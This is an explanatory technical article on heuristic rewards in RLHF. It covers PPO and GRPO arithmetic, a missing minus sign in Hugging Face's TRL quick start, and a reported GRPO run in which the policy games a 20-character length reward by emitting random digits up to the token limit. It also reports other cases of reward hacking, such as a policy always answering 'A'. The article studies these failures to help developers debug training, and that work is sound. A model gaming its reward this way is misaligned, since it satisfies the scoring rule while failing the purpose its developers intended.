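# Length, format and repetition rewards as stand-ins for learned rewards in RLHF

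## What a heuristic reward replaces, and what a test with one can show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments about alternative answers, train a second model, called a reward model or learned reward, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model until its answers score higher with the reward model. A heuristic reward is a fixed rule that replaces the reward model and needs no training. It is usually a few lines of code that score an answer on surface features such as length, layout or repetition. Developers mostly use heuristic rewards to test training software or to steer real training runs, and occasionally as a baseline for comparison with reward models.

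### The training loop

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In RLHF, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program draws one token, appends it and repeats the step until the policy produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches the token limit. The program scores the finished text, called a completion, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring completions more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats with new prompts. The usual arrangement, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives one score at the end of the text and zero at every token before it, so a single number guides the update for the whole completion.

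That number normally comes from a reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on the method, showed labelers a piece of text with four continuations and asked them to pick the best. They then took a copy of the language model, gave it a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it so that the chosen continuation outscored the other three. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's later work on summarizing Reddit posts, which used pairs. If the reward model gives the preferred completion the score r_c and the rejected one the score r_r, training minimizes

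loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and developers have to choose one. Huang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries in the dataset had an average score of zero.

A reward model is awkward to use for testing a training program because someone has to train it first and it takes up GPU memory. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons for stylistic tasks and 60,000 for summaries, and Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 92,858 pairs. The training program typically holds three or four models in GPU memory at once, and for policies of 6.9 billion parameters Huang and colleagues had to move the reward model and a frozen reference model to the CPU.

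Testing is harder still because nobody knows the right score for a given text, and people disagree about it. When Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on summaries, two labelers picked the same summary out of four in 46 percent of cases and two of the researchers did so in 61 percent, where chance would give 25. The largest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained predicted the human choice in only 68.9 percent of validation pairs, and the smallest in 62.8 percent. They also trained each size from four random seeds. For the middle size, the average score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2.4, while the accuracy hardly changed. A developer whose training run ends with an average reward of 3.1 therefore cannot tell from that number whether the program worked correctly.

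A bad result does not show that the program is faulty either. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the smallest model reached a higher total reward than the others, but GPT-3.5, which they used as a judge, preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces. The optimizer had worked well, but the reward model had given high scores to useless summaries.

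### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Early RLHF used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO relies on the advantage, which is how much better a completion scored than expected. It makes the completion's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The expected score comes from another network, the value model, which PPO trains to predict the final score from the text so far. PPO also clips its updates. In Huang and colleagues' settings, once a token's probability has reached 1.2 times its value at the start of the round when the advantage is positive, or 0.8 times when it is negative, moving it further in that direction during the round does not improve the objective.

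Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. The policy writes several completions to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for the algorithm in the company's training library TRL, gives the advantage of completion i as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r holds the rewards of the whole group. Take a rule that awards minus the distance from 80 words, and four completions of 40, 60, 80 and 100 words. The rewards are −40, −20, 0 and −20, with a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of about 14.1. The advantages come out at −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0, so the update pushes toward the completion of 80 words and away from the one of 40. Multiplying all four rewards by ten, or adding a hundred to each, would change none of this. Had all four completions run to 60 words, each would equal the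 mean, and the prompt would have taught the policy nothing.

Both algorithms can carry a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the optimizer works on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the completion, π the policy, ρ the starting model and β the strength of the charge. They gave several reasons for it. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy that they trained on a sentiment score wrote continuations such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

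*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty slows training and that recent projects with rule-based rewards leave it out. TRL sets β to zero by default. The paper warns that where a reward model or another language model supplies the score, leaving the penalty out risks reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. For a heuristic reward, one of the 2019 reasons for the penalty no longer applies, since a word count is as accurate on nonsense as on prose. The need to keep the text coherent remains and is arguably greater, because a word count does not favor prose over nonsense.

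### Rules for length, format and repetition

A length reward depends on the number of characters, words or tokens in the completion. It may increase with length, penalize text beyond a limit, or, like the 80-word rule above, increase as the length gets closer to a target. The open-source library Oumi includes rules of this last kind, and a comment in its code describes them as toys for experimentation and demonstration. The Oumi function's name refers to tokens, but the code splits the text at spaces, so for English it comes closer to counting words.

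A format reward scores whether a response has a required structure. One example in Hugging Face's *Implementing GRPO in TRL*, a course page for beginners, checks for reasoning inside one pair of tags followed by an answer inside another. It gives 1 if the reasoning has more than 20 characters and the answer is not empty, 0.5 if the tags are present but contain less than that, and 0 otherwise. A correctly tagged response with 21 characters of filler and a wrong answer would therefore get the full score. A correctness reward instead compares the final answer with a known solution. The survey by Yang and colleagues classifies both as rules, but in mathematics a correctness reward measures at least part of what the developer wants.

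A repetition penalty is a negative reward for word sequences that recur within one completion. A simple version subtracts the share of three-word sequences that have already appeared. "The ship sailed on the ship sailed on" contains six three-word sequences, two of them repeats, so it would lose a third of a point.

"Repetition penalty" is also the name of a sampling setting, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred in the text. The setting affects output only while it is switched on, whereas the training penalty changes the model's weights, so the policy itself comes to repeat less. If a developer leaves the sampling setting on during training, it may work against the training penalty, because the completions being scored contain less repetition than the policy would produce unaided and the penalty has less to correct.

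### Fixed penalties in early RLHF

Ziegler and colleagues already used rules of this sort alongside a learned reward in 2019. Their policy wrote 24 tokens, and they wanted labelers to see text that ended like a sentence, so their program cut the text at a period between tokens 16 and 24. During reinforcement learning, it gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without such a period. They described the period as a crude approximation of the end of a sentence, good enough to make the labelers' task easier. For summaries, the program required a newline between tokens 55 and 75, with the same −1 reward if it was missing. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced the original code with nearly identical learning curves, explains that the program cuts the text, runs the reward model on what remains, and then overwrites the score with −1 if the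 period is missing, so the learned score has no effect in those cases.

For the later summarization work, Huang and colleagues reconstructed a similar rule. They saw that OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within 48 tokens, and they suspected that OpenAI had replaced the score of any unfinished summary with −1. They adopted this rule as the "EOS trick", named after the end-of-sequence token, which is another name for the end-of-text token. They used it partly to discourage length and partly to handle summaries without an end-of-text token, whose score was undefined because the reward model had been trained only on its output at that token.

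The −1 penalty deters a policy from leaving texts unfinished only if its finished texts would score above −1. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's text, so −1 lay one standard deviation below the initial average. If a text would score −2, the policy gains by dropping the period. Huang and colleagues print a sample in which their largest reward model gave −1.66 to a human-written summary and −3.42 to a summary from a model before reinforcement learning, both lower than the penalty for never finishing. Their trained models did learn to end every summary, but they credit this to a clear separation between the end-of-text token and the padding token that fills up short texts, so the result does not show what the −1 contributed.

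### Testing, shaping and comparing

A developer testing the program uses the reward as a known input and checks whether the software responds to it correctly. The generated text doesn't need to be good. A quick-start example in TRL that rewarded completions of about twenty characters could be used for such a test, even though few people would want the resulting model.

In shaping, by contrast, the developer keeps the reward model. The heuristic reward is added to another reward to push the policy toward a property that the main score misses or captures too weakly. The −1 for unfinished summaries is one example. In another, a recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for imitating the reasoning stage of DeepSeek's R1 model combines a correctness reward with a format reward. Yang and colleagues caution that every added component gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

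A heuristic can also serve as a baseline that a learned reward should beat. If a trivial rule does as well, the labels and hardware behind the learned reward have added little. Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with a rule that wrote summaries, by copying the first three sentences, rather than one that rewarded them. Labelers preferred these summaries to those of the policy trained with 60,000 human labels, by 55 to 45 on Reddit posts and by 60 to 40 on news articles. Later researchers compared rewards and found that a reward for length alone nearly matched a reward model.

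### What a known optimum brings to light

The same 2019 paper contains an early test with a known reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and declared its score to be the true reward, so that they could check the rest of the system against it. This was a trained model and so not a heuristic reward in the strict sense, but the logic carries over. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has the form

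π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

They estimated the reward of this ideal policy by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, PPO still fell well short of that reward, but longer training closed most of the gap. They also simulated labelers who always chose the continuation with the higher true reward. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as direct access to the true reward. A developer can therefore also test the code that learns rewards by using a known reward to generate the labels.

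With a length reward, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all completions of the same length by the same factor. The ideal policy therefore changes how often each length occurs, but not the relative probabilities of completions of the same length. A developer can predict the whole histogram of lengths from samples of the starting model. If the text at a given length also gets worse, the ideal policy did not require that change. When β is zero, the formula no longer applies, and all texts of the right length are equally optimal.

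Sign errors are the easiest bugs to catch with a heuristic reward. A user who posted *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs* on Hugging Face's forum noticed that the example's reward was missing a minus sign, so it rewarded distance from the target. With a learned reward, such an error can go unnoticed for longer. At OpenAI, a code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, but because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training finished. With a length reward, the same bug would have made lengths move away from the target.

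A GRPO run with a single reward rule won't reveal a scaling error. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a reward that is ten times too large produces the same advantages as a correct one. The error appears only when the developer turns off the division, which TRL allows, or adds a second reward. If one rule's reward varies by hundreds because it counts characters, and another gives 0 or 1 for format, their sum is in effect a length reward.

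The loss function can also influence completion length independently of the reward. The original GRPO loss divided each completion's contribution by its number of tokens, and the Hugging Face manual cites work showing that this biases training with respect to length. In a test of a length reward, both this bias and the reward can affect the measured length. Running the test twice, with one target above the starting length and one below it, would help separate the two effects.

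A length reward is most useful for testing end-of-text handling, because the policy cannot hit a short target unless it can stop. Huang and colleagues warn against the common practice of using one token for both end-of-text and padding. When the two share a token, the training program ignores it during the supervised fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning, and the model often fails to learn to stop. In a length test, most completions would then run to the token limit, and a rule that counts tokens would give them all the same reward. TRL logs the share of completions that were cut off and the share whose whole group received the same reward, and both would be close to one.

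A length reward can also help test whether updates reach the policy. Hugging Face's own test code for the GRPO trainer runs a tiny model on completions of at most eight tokens, with a tiny reward model, and then checks that every parameter has changed. That test would pass even if the sign of the updates were reversed. With a length reward, a test can check that completions get longer or shorter as intended. It can also detect when new weights don't reach the program that writes the completions. Many setups use a separate, faster program for this, which in one TRL mode runs in its own process on its own GPUs. If the new weights never arrived there, the parameters in the trainer would change but the completion lengths would not.

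A test with a heuristic reward leaves out the reward model and the code around it. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models' outputs at tokens other than the last were almost always negative and were not valid scores, so a program that reads the score one position too early would give the optimizer invalid rewards. A length reward never runs that code, so it cannot expose the error. A length reward is also unusually easy to learn from, because completions to one prompt nearly always differ in length and so nearly every group provides a training signal, whereas a correctness reward on hard problems often gives every completion in a group a zero.

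Human readers have to judge whether the answers improve, and even their judgments can mislead. In the 2019 study, labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. The policy copied whole sentences from the post in 71 percent of cases, and Ziegler and colleagues came to suspect that some labelers had mainly checked for copied text, because that was quick to do.

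## A twenty-character target in the TRL library

The GRPO page in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library opens with a quick-start script. In early 2025, this script trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries, but did not use the summaries. The only reward came from a length rule, described in a code comment as favoring completions close to 20 characters, or three to four words. According to Hugging Face, the run took about a day on eight GPUs.

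### The missing minus sign

In version 0.14 of the manual, the rule for a completion of L characters was

reward = |20 − L|.

This is the distance from the target. A completion of exactly 20 characters earned 0, the lowest possible score, while one of 100 characters earned 80 and one of 1,000 earned 980. An older front page of the code repository, Hugging Face's *TRL*, had the same line under a similar comment. The user who queried the rule in March 2025 assumed that the manual was right and asked what they were missing. A second user in the thread, *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*, had run into the same question and reported it to the developers. By April, Hugging Face had corrected the rule to

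reward = −|20 − L|.

In GRPO, the faulty rule pushes the policy exactly as strongly as the correct one, but in the opposite direction. Reversing the sign of every reward in a group also reverses the sign of the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so each advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. For example, the faulty rule gives completions of 60, 100, 200 and 400 characters rewards of 40, 80, 180 and 380, which produce advantages of −0.99, −0.68, +0.08 and +1.60. Under the corrected rule, the 400-character completion has an advantage of −1.60.

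The average reward should rise during training in both cases, because the optimizer raises whatever number the rule returns. With the corrected rule, it rises from a negative value toward 0. With the faulty one, it rises from a positive value toward roughly a thousand, because the default limit was 256 tokens and ordinary English averages about four characters per token. The two curves can look alike, and their shape can't reveal the mistake because the program computes the reward from the faulty line. A developer who knew that the corrected rule never returns a positive number could spot the error from the scale of the axis, but someone who copied the faulty script had no reason to expect a negative one. To find the mistake, a developer has to check the completions, or at least their average length, which TRL logs separately.

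OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's announcement of the work by Ziegler and colleagues, also describes the sign error that led an OpenAI model to write only sexually explicit text. Labelers were rating samples during training and could have noticed the problem, but they had no way to stop the run. OpenAI suggested giving them an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker halt production.

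### Distinct characters, then correct answers

By version 0.22, Hugging Face had dropped the 20-character target. The new quick start used prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions for chat models, and its reward function supposedly favored completions with more unique letters. But the code counts all distinct characters, including spaces, digits and punctuation, and treats capital and lowercase letters as different. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" scores 28, for 26 lowercase letters, one capital and the space. A line of 40 different Chinese characters would score 40, and Qwen models can write Chinese. A developer who took the name literally might expect the reward to level off at 26 and mistake a higher value for a bug.

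The same rule had already appeared elsewhere in the manual, accurately named "unique characters". Hugging Face used it in a sample script for training a model of 72 billion parameters on five machines with eight GPUs each. A comment in the script labels it a dummy reward, which is suitable for an example about distributing work across machines.

The quick start in the version 1.6 manual now uses a correctness reward. Hugging Face trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a dataset of mathematics problems, and shows the reward curves a newcomer should expect. A rising curve now means that more final answers match the known solutions. This reward is less convenient than a length rule for testing the program, because a model this small may fail every attempt at a hard problem.

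### Mukherjee's run

The corrected rule can fail as well. Ishan Mukherjee used it in a first experiment with GRPO, which aimed for 20-character summaries of Reddit posts, and described the outcome in a blog post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*. Mukherjee kept the quick-start script almost unchanged but switched to a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and trained on four H100 GPUs. The policy wrote eight completions for each post, with the default limit of 256 tokens. Mukherjee also added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The default coefficient is 0.04 in version 0.14 of the manual and zero in later versions, so a script that relies on the default trains on a different objective depending on the library version.

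Before the run had covered one percent of the dataset, the policy was answering every post with random digits until it hit the token limit. Each completion was 256 characters long. The average reward and the spread of rewards within groups both went flat.

GRPO can push a policy toward such text even though the text misses the target by 236 characters. Suppose a group contains four completions (instead of eight, to simplify the arithmetic) of 1,040, 900, 500 and 256 characters. The mean reward is −654 and the standard deviation is about 312.

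| Characters | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,040 | −1,020 | −1.17 |
| 900 | −880 | −0.72 |
| 500 | −480 | +0.56 |
| 256 | −236 | +1.34 |

The update makes the string of 256 characters much more probable, because GRPO compares it only with the other three. Once every completion has 256 characters, every reward is −236, so the standard deviation is zero and no reward differs from the mean. Training programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is zero. The length rule then no longer affects the policy, although the completions are still almost thirteen times the target length.

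At that point only the KL penalty still drove the updates. Until then it had been very weak. TRL estimates the KL divergence at each token as

d = ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1,

where π is the probability that the policy gives the token and ρ the probability that the starting model gives it. The slope of d with respect to log π is 1 − ρ/π. For a token that the policy favors more than the starting model did, this slope is below 1, so the penalty pulls the token back with a force of at most β, here 0.001. The advantages in the table push with forces between 0.56 and 1.34, several hundred times as strong or more. When the advantages vanished, the small pull was all that remained. TRL's default optimizer, AdamW, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so even a small pull can move the weights at an appreciable rate once the larger gradients have faded from its averages.

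Mukherjee reports that the KL divergence, which had become high during the collapse, quickly fell and then hovered around 0.05 for the rest of the run. This figure is an average per token, so its low value does not mean that the policy had returned to the starting model. Over 256 tokens it adds up to about 12.8, which means a typical string of digits was still about 360,000 (e^12.8) times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The average is low because, after twenty random digits, the starting model is also likely to produce another digit, so the policy only has to differ substantially from it in the first few tokens.

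### Why digits

Mukherjee does not explain why the policy settled on digits. One possible reason is that the reward depends on characters, while the length limit is set in tokens. This is an inference from the code and the reported lengths, and nobody appears to have tested it. In Hugging Face's example, " in the sky." has 12 characters and four tokens, or three characters per token. A completion that never stops always has 256 tokens, so its reward depends only on how many characters each token contains. At four characters per token, it has 1,024 characters and scores −1,004. At one character per token, it has 256 and scores −236, which is about the best score possible without stopping.

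The reported lengths fit this explanation well, since a completion with 256 tokens and 256 characters averages one character per token. But other one-character tokens, such as punctuation marks, would have scored the same as digits, so a second run might have ended with those.

It also leaves open why the policy didn't stop earlier. If seven completions in a group have 256 characters and the eighth stops after 100, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. One early stop would have restarted learning in the right direction, so the collapse could last only if the policy almost never produced one. If the end-of-text token had a probability of one in 100,000 at each position, about one group in fifty would contain an early stop, since eight completions have 2,048 positions in total. The actual probability was presumably even lower. A long string of random digits has no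 natural place to end, which may be why the policy drifted into text that so rarely ended.

Making the rule count tokens as well could test the inference. Every unfinished completion would then score −236 whether it contained digits or prose, so digits would lose their advantage. If the policy still ended up writing digits, the inference would be wrong.

Mukherjee suggests several remedies, including a lower token limit to make it easier for the model to reach 20 coherent characters. Given the inference above, a modest reduction may not help. With a limit of 64 tokens, unfinished prose has about 256 characters and scores −236, while 64 digits score −44. With a limit of 20, a string of 20 digits gets a perfect score. At four characters per token, unfinished prose beats digits only when the limit is below eight tokens.

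Mukherjee also suggests a stronger KL penalty. At the old default of 0.04, the advantages in the table would still push a favored token at least fourteen times as hard as the penalty pulls it back, though over many updates a steady pull could matter more than this comparison implies. Other suggestions are a larger model, a better system prompt, and a penalty from a strong language model that judges coherence. The judge would address the problem most directly, but it would bring a model back into the scoring, so a developer who chose a length rule to avoid that would have gained little.

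### Toy rewards in other documentation

Many newcomers first encounter reinforcement learning for language models through rules like this. Hugging Face's beginners' course starts with a reward equal to the number of characters in the output, so longer outputs always score higher. The course also includes the corrected 20-character rule but describes the target as 20 tokens, which would be closer to 80 characters in English.

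A reward for more characters creates the opposite incentive from Mukherjee's rule. Once the policy has learned never to stop, it can raise its reward only by choosing tokens with more characters, such as very long words. A later version of the TRL manual offers a variant that counts tokens. Under that rule, once all completions reach the limit, they all get the same score, which is the highest available.

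The *Reward Function* page in the manual of Swift, another open-source training library, has a dummy rule that gives completions 1 if they are longer than 1,024 characters and 0 otherwise. A model that normally writes 300 characters would get 0 every time and learn nothing. Few completions would cross the threshold under TRL's old limit of 256 tokens, because 256 tokens of ordinary English come to about 1,024 characters. The example is also missing a colon after the class definition, which causes a syntax error, whereas the missing minus sign in TRL raised no error and a reader could have trained on it for a day.

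Oumi's toy rules set targets of 5, 10 or 20 words and come in two forms. One is the negative distance from the target, as in TRL. The other is x · e^(1 − x), where x is the number of words divided by the target. It peaks at 1 when the length matches the target and flattens out far above it, so with a target of 20, a 200-word completion scores only 0.0012. Both forms count words by splitting the text at spaces, so with that same target, a policy that never stops could get a perfect score by placing 19 spaces among 256 tokens of nonsense.

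In chat format, a length rule may count messages instead of characters. Python's length function returns the number of characters when a completion is plain text, as in the Reddit dataset. In chat datasets, TRL passes each completion to the reward function as a list of messages, usually just one, so the same function returns 1. The corrected 20-character rule would then give every such completion −19, and "longer is better" would give each one 1. Hugging Face's unique-letters example avoids this by extracting the text from the message first. The version in the 72-billion-parameter script does not, but the mistake would be obvious there because Python cannot build a set from such messages and would stop with an error.

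| Rule | All completions in a group score the same when |
|---|---|
| Distance from 20 characters (Hugging Face) | they are all equally far from 20, so 10 and 30 characters also tie |
| Number of characters (Hugging Face) | they all have the same number of characters |
| Number of tokens (Hugging Face) | they all have the same number of tokens, for instance at the limit |
| 1 above 1,024 characters, otherwise 0 (Swift) | they are all above the threshold or all below it |
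| Distance from 20 words (Oumi) | they are all equally far from 20 words, whatever their length in tokens |
| Python's length function on one-message chats | always |

Zero spread in the rewards can therefore mean that the policy has solved the task, that it is stuck, or that the rule is broken. With the 20-character rule, we can distinguish these cases by the average reward. It is 0 if every completion has exactly 20 characters, −236 in Mukherjee's collapse, and −19 from the first step if the rule counts messages instead of characters.

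### Warning signs in the logs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) catalogues failures from training runs on one or a few GPUs, most of which used correctness rewards to train models on mathematics, search and programming. Verma reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. Verma recommends watching the spread of the rewards, the KL divergence, the gradient size, the share of badly formatted outputs, and the entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. The book's thresholds are meant as starting points for a developer's own measurements.

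Two of the catalogue's entries match Mukherjee's run. In the first, which Verma calls repetition hacking, the reward stays flat or rises while the KL divergence grows and the text turns into nonsense, typically between steps 50 and 150. The recommended remedies include a KL coefficient of at least 0.005, five times Mukherjee's. In the second, advantage collapse, the spread of rewards falls to zero while the average does not, and the gradient shrinks abruptly, typically between steps 30 and 80. Mukherjee's policy first moved far from the starting model and wrote nonsense, and then its groups became uniform.

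Verma's remedies for advantage collapse fit this case poorly, because they are meant for groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Verma recommends a more finely graded reward, but the length rule already distinguished answers one character apart. Filtering out prompts that are too easy or too hard would not have helped, because the policy answered every prompt with digits. Dynamic sampling discards uniform groups and draws new ones until some have varied rewards, but in a complete collapse every new group would have been uniform too.

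Monitoring entropy might not have revealed that the policy was producing nothing but digits. Verma considers entropy the most predictive of the signals and advises intervening when it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. But if the policy chose each digit at random with equal probability, its entropy would be the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, which is too high to trigger a low-entropy alarm.

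The spread needs careful interpretation because TRL has changed what it logs as reward_std. In version 0.14, this was the average standard deviation within groups. In the manual for version 1.6, Hugging Face defines it as the standard deviation over the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains two groups, and every completion scores −236 in one and −100 in the other. The standard deviation over the batch is 68, although the policy can learn nothing from either group. A separate metric, the fraction of samples whose group has no spread, would be 1 and reveal the problem.

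Many developers watch the loss first, but they can learn little from it in either case. A contributor to the Hugging Face forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* explained why to a user whose loss looked suspiciously small. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so with one update per batch of completions they cancel in the printed loss, and only β times the KL divergence remains. The user's final KL divergence of about 0.00055, multiplied by a β of 0.04, came to 0.000022, almost exactly the reported loss. The gradient showed that the policy was still learning, because each advantage raises or lowers the probability of its own completion even when the advantages sum to zero. The cancellation is exact when the loss averages over each completion's tokens first, as in version 0.14, and only approximate when longer completions carry more weight.

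By the same calculation, Mukherjee's loss after the collapse would have been around 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005, which is no more alarming than the healthy run's loss. The gradient is more informative. When the groups become uniform, it shrinks but does not disappear if there is a KL penalty, and it would vanish with β at zero, TRL's current default. Mukherjee had also turned on the option that logs the completions, and the rows of digits were obvious there. In a 2026 experiment on legal questions, the completions also filled the token limit, but with prose, which takes longer to recognize as a failure.

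## A 2023 test of PPO with a computed length reward

About a year and a half before the TRL example, three researchers at the Chinese AI company MEGVII used output length to test PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Actual Combat* (Fan, Hu and Zhou, 2023) replaced the reward model with a computed score so that errors in a learned reward could not affect the outcome. The study is early and small, with one base model (a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model further pretrained in Chinese) and about 500 test prompts per length experiment. The paper labels some of its experiments incomplete.

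Fan and colleagues used trlX, an open-source library in which the reward model is easy to replace. According to trlX's *API* page, the developer supplies a function that receives the generated texts and returns one number for each. The library's front page, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, gives two examples, one that counts the word "cats" and one that returns the length of the text. trlX's *Examples* describes a test that came with the library, in which a language model of about a million parameters looks for the shortest path through a graph and trains entirely on a CPU. Fan and colleagues' test was closer to real RLHF because a much larger model had to answer ordinary questions in prose.

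### Exam questions and the answer A

Fan and colleagues first tried a task with right and wrong answers. They collected multiple-choice questions from Chinese high school exams and used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The reward had two parts, one for answering the question as multiple choice and one for choosing the correct option.

The base model sometimes failed to choose an option on multiple-choice questions. When asked which of four factors did not help turn the United States and the Soviet Union from allies into rivals, it repeated a phrase about conflict between the two states a dozen times and named no option. PPO quickly trained it to name one, but further training did not improve its accuracy, and it ended up choosing A for every question. In the paper's example, the whole response is "The answer is A", but the correct option was C.

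A policy earns the part of the reward for form by answering with any letter, but it earns the other part only when the letter is correct. If the correct options are spread evenly over four letters, a policy that can't tell right from wrong is correct a quarter of the time whichever letter it picks, so always choosing A does as well as any other strategy. If A is correct slightly more often, say in 28 percent of the training questions, always choosing A is the best such a policy can do. Fan and colleagues do not report how often A was correct, so either explanation is possible.

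They also trained the base model on the same questions by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce reference answers. That model learned the form in less than one pass through the data and also became more accurate. Fan and colleagues concluded that PPO can teach a style of answering but not the knowledge behind the answers. That conclusion is too general to draw from one experiment, and developers have since used correctness rewards to improve models at mathematics. But it explains why they next chose length, a task that required no new knowledge.

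### An all-or-nothing reward

For a target of T tokens, an output of L tokens and a tolerance e, the paper gives the reward as

reward = 1 if (T − L) < e · T, and 0 otherwise.

With a target of 100 tokens and a tolerance of 50 percent, an output of 40 tokens misses by 60 and gets 0, while one of 60 tokens misses by 40 and gets 1. But the printed formula lacks an absolute value, so it sets a minimum length and no maximum. For an output of 5,000 tokens, T − L is −4,900, which is less than 50, so the output gets 1. The paper's text, however, describes the acceptable range as 50 to 150 tokens, which corresponds to |T − L|.

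Unlike the 20-character rule in TRL, this reward does not increase as an output's length gets closer to the target range. Outputs of 5 and 49 tokens both get 0, and everything inside the range gets 1. As with Swift's 1,024-character threshold, the policy can learn only if some of its outputs already fall within the range. If 70 percent do, PPO's value model learns to predict a reward of about 0.7, so a valid output has an advantage of about +0.3 and an invalid one about −0.7. When Fan and colleagues set the target to 1,000 tokens, the base model produced no valid outputs, so PPO would have had nothing to reinforce.

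The table gives the share of valid outputs for three fixed targets. An output counted as valid if its length was within 50 percent of the target and it contained no corrupted characters.

| Target | Base model | After PPO | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 70.0% | 100.0% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| 20 tokens | 36.1% | 87.5% | 55.4% | 27.7% |
| 10 tokens | 48.9% | 70.1% | 63.4% | 46.5% |

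For the 100-token target, the mean length rose from 36.75 to 101.75 tokens. The starting mean is hard to reconcile with 70 percent of the outputs having at least 50 tokens. Those outputs alone would contribute at least 35 tokens to the mean, so the other 30 percent could average no more than about six tokens, and nearly all the valid outputs would have to be close to the 50-token minimum. One of the two figures may be wrong, or they may come from different sets of outputs.

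The comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weak evidence about PPO because those models had to follow an instruction to write a certain number of tokens, whereas the trained policy had one target length throughout training and could meet it without using the instruction. Fan and colleagues warn against concluding that their base model controls length better than GPT-4.

A mean so close to 100 makes sense even though the reward is the same everywhere inside the range, because the policy's output lengths vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 25 tokens. With a mean of 60, about a third of the outputs would be shorter than 50 tokens, while with a mean of 100, only about 5 percent would fall outside the range. The policy therefore earns more reward on average by moving its mean length toward the middle.

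This mean doesn't show whether the training code had the same flaw as the printed formula, because a rule with only a minimum would also push lengths well above 50. A run with two targets is more informative.

### Several targets, and supervised fine-tuning

In that run, each prompt asked for either 50 or 100 tokens. PPO raised the valid share from 59.3 percent to 87.1 percent. It reached 95.8 percent when Fan and colleagues first trained the policy on the 100-token target alone and then on both. Under the printed formula, a policy that always wrote 100 tokens would earn the full reward on every prompt, yet all its answers to the 50-token prompts would be invalid, because the valid range for those prompts is 25 to 75 tokens. A valid share of 95.8 percent would be an odd result of such a reward, so the code most likely used the absolute value, which is missing from the printed formula.

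Fan and colleagues take the same run as evidence that the policy could distinguish the two instructions. The percentages don't establish this, because the two valid ranges overlap between 50 and 75 tokens. A policy that always wrote 60 tokens, whatever the instruction, would score 100 percent. The mean length for each instruction would have shown whether the policy distinguished them.

When the prompts could ask for any length, PPO had much less effect. The base model produced valid outputs in 66.8 percent of cases. Fan and colleagues compared PPO with several forms of supervised fine-tuning:

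| Method | Valid outputs, any requested length |
|---|---|
| PPO | 77.6% in one table, 76.9% in another |
| Fine-tuning on answers of the requested length | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the token count stated in the training text | 76.8% |
| The same, with one worked example in the prompt | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning followed by PPO | 77.6% |

With about 500 test prompts, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is one answer, and each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. The difference is therefore too small to distinguish PPO from the better fine-tuned models. The paper's claim that PPO after fine-tuning helps further is plausible if the baseline is fine-tuning alone, at 73.8 percent. Compared with PPO alone, the gain is 0.7 points or zero, depending on which of the two PPO figures is right.

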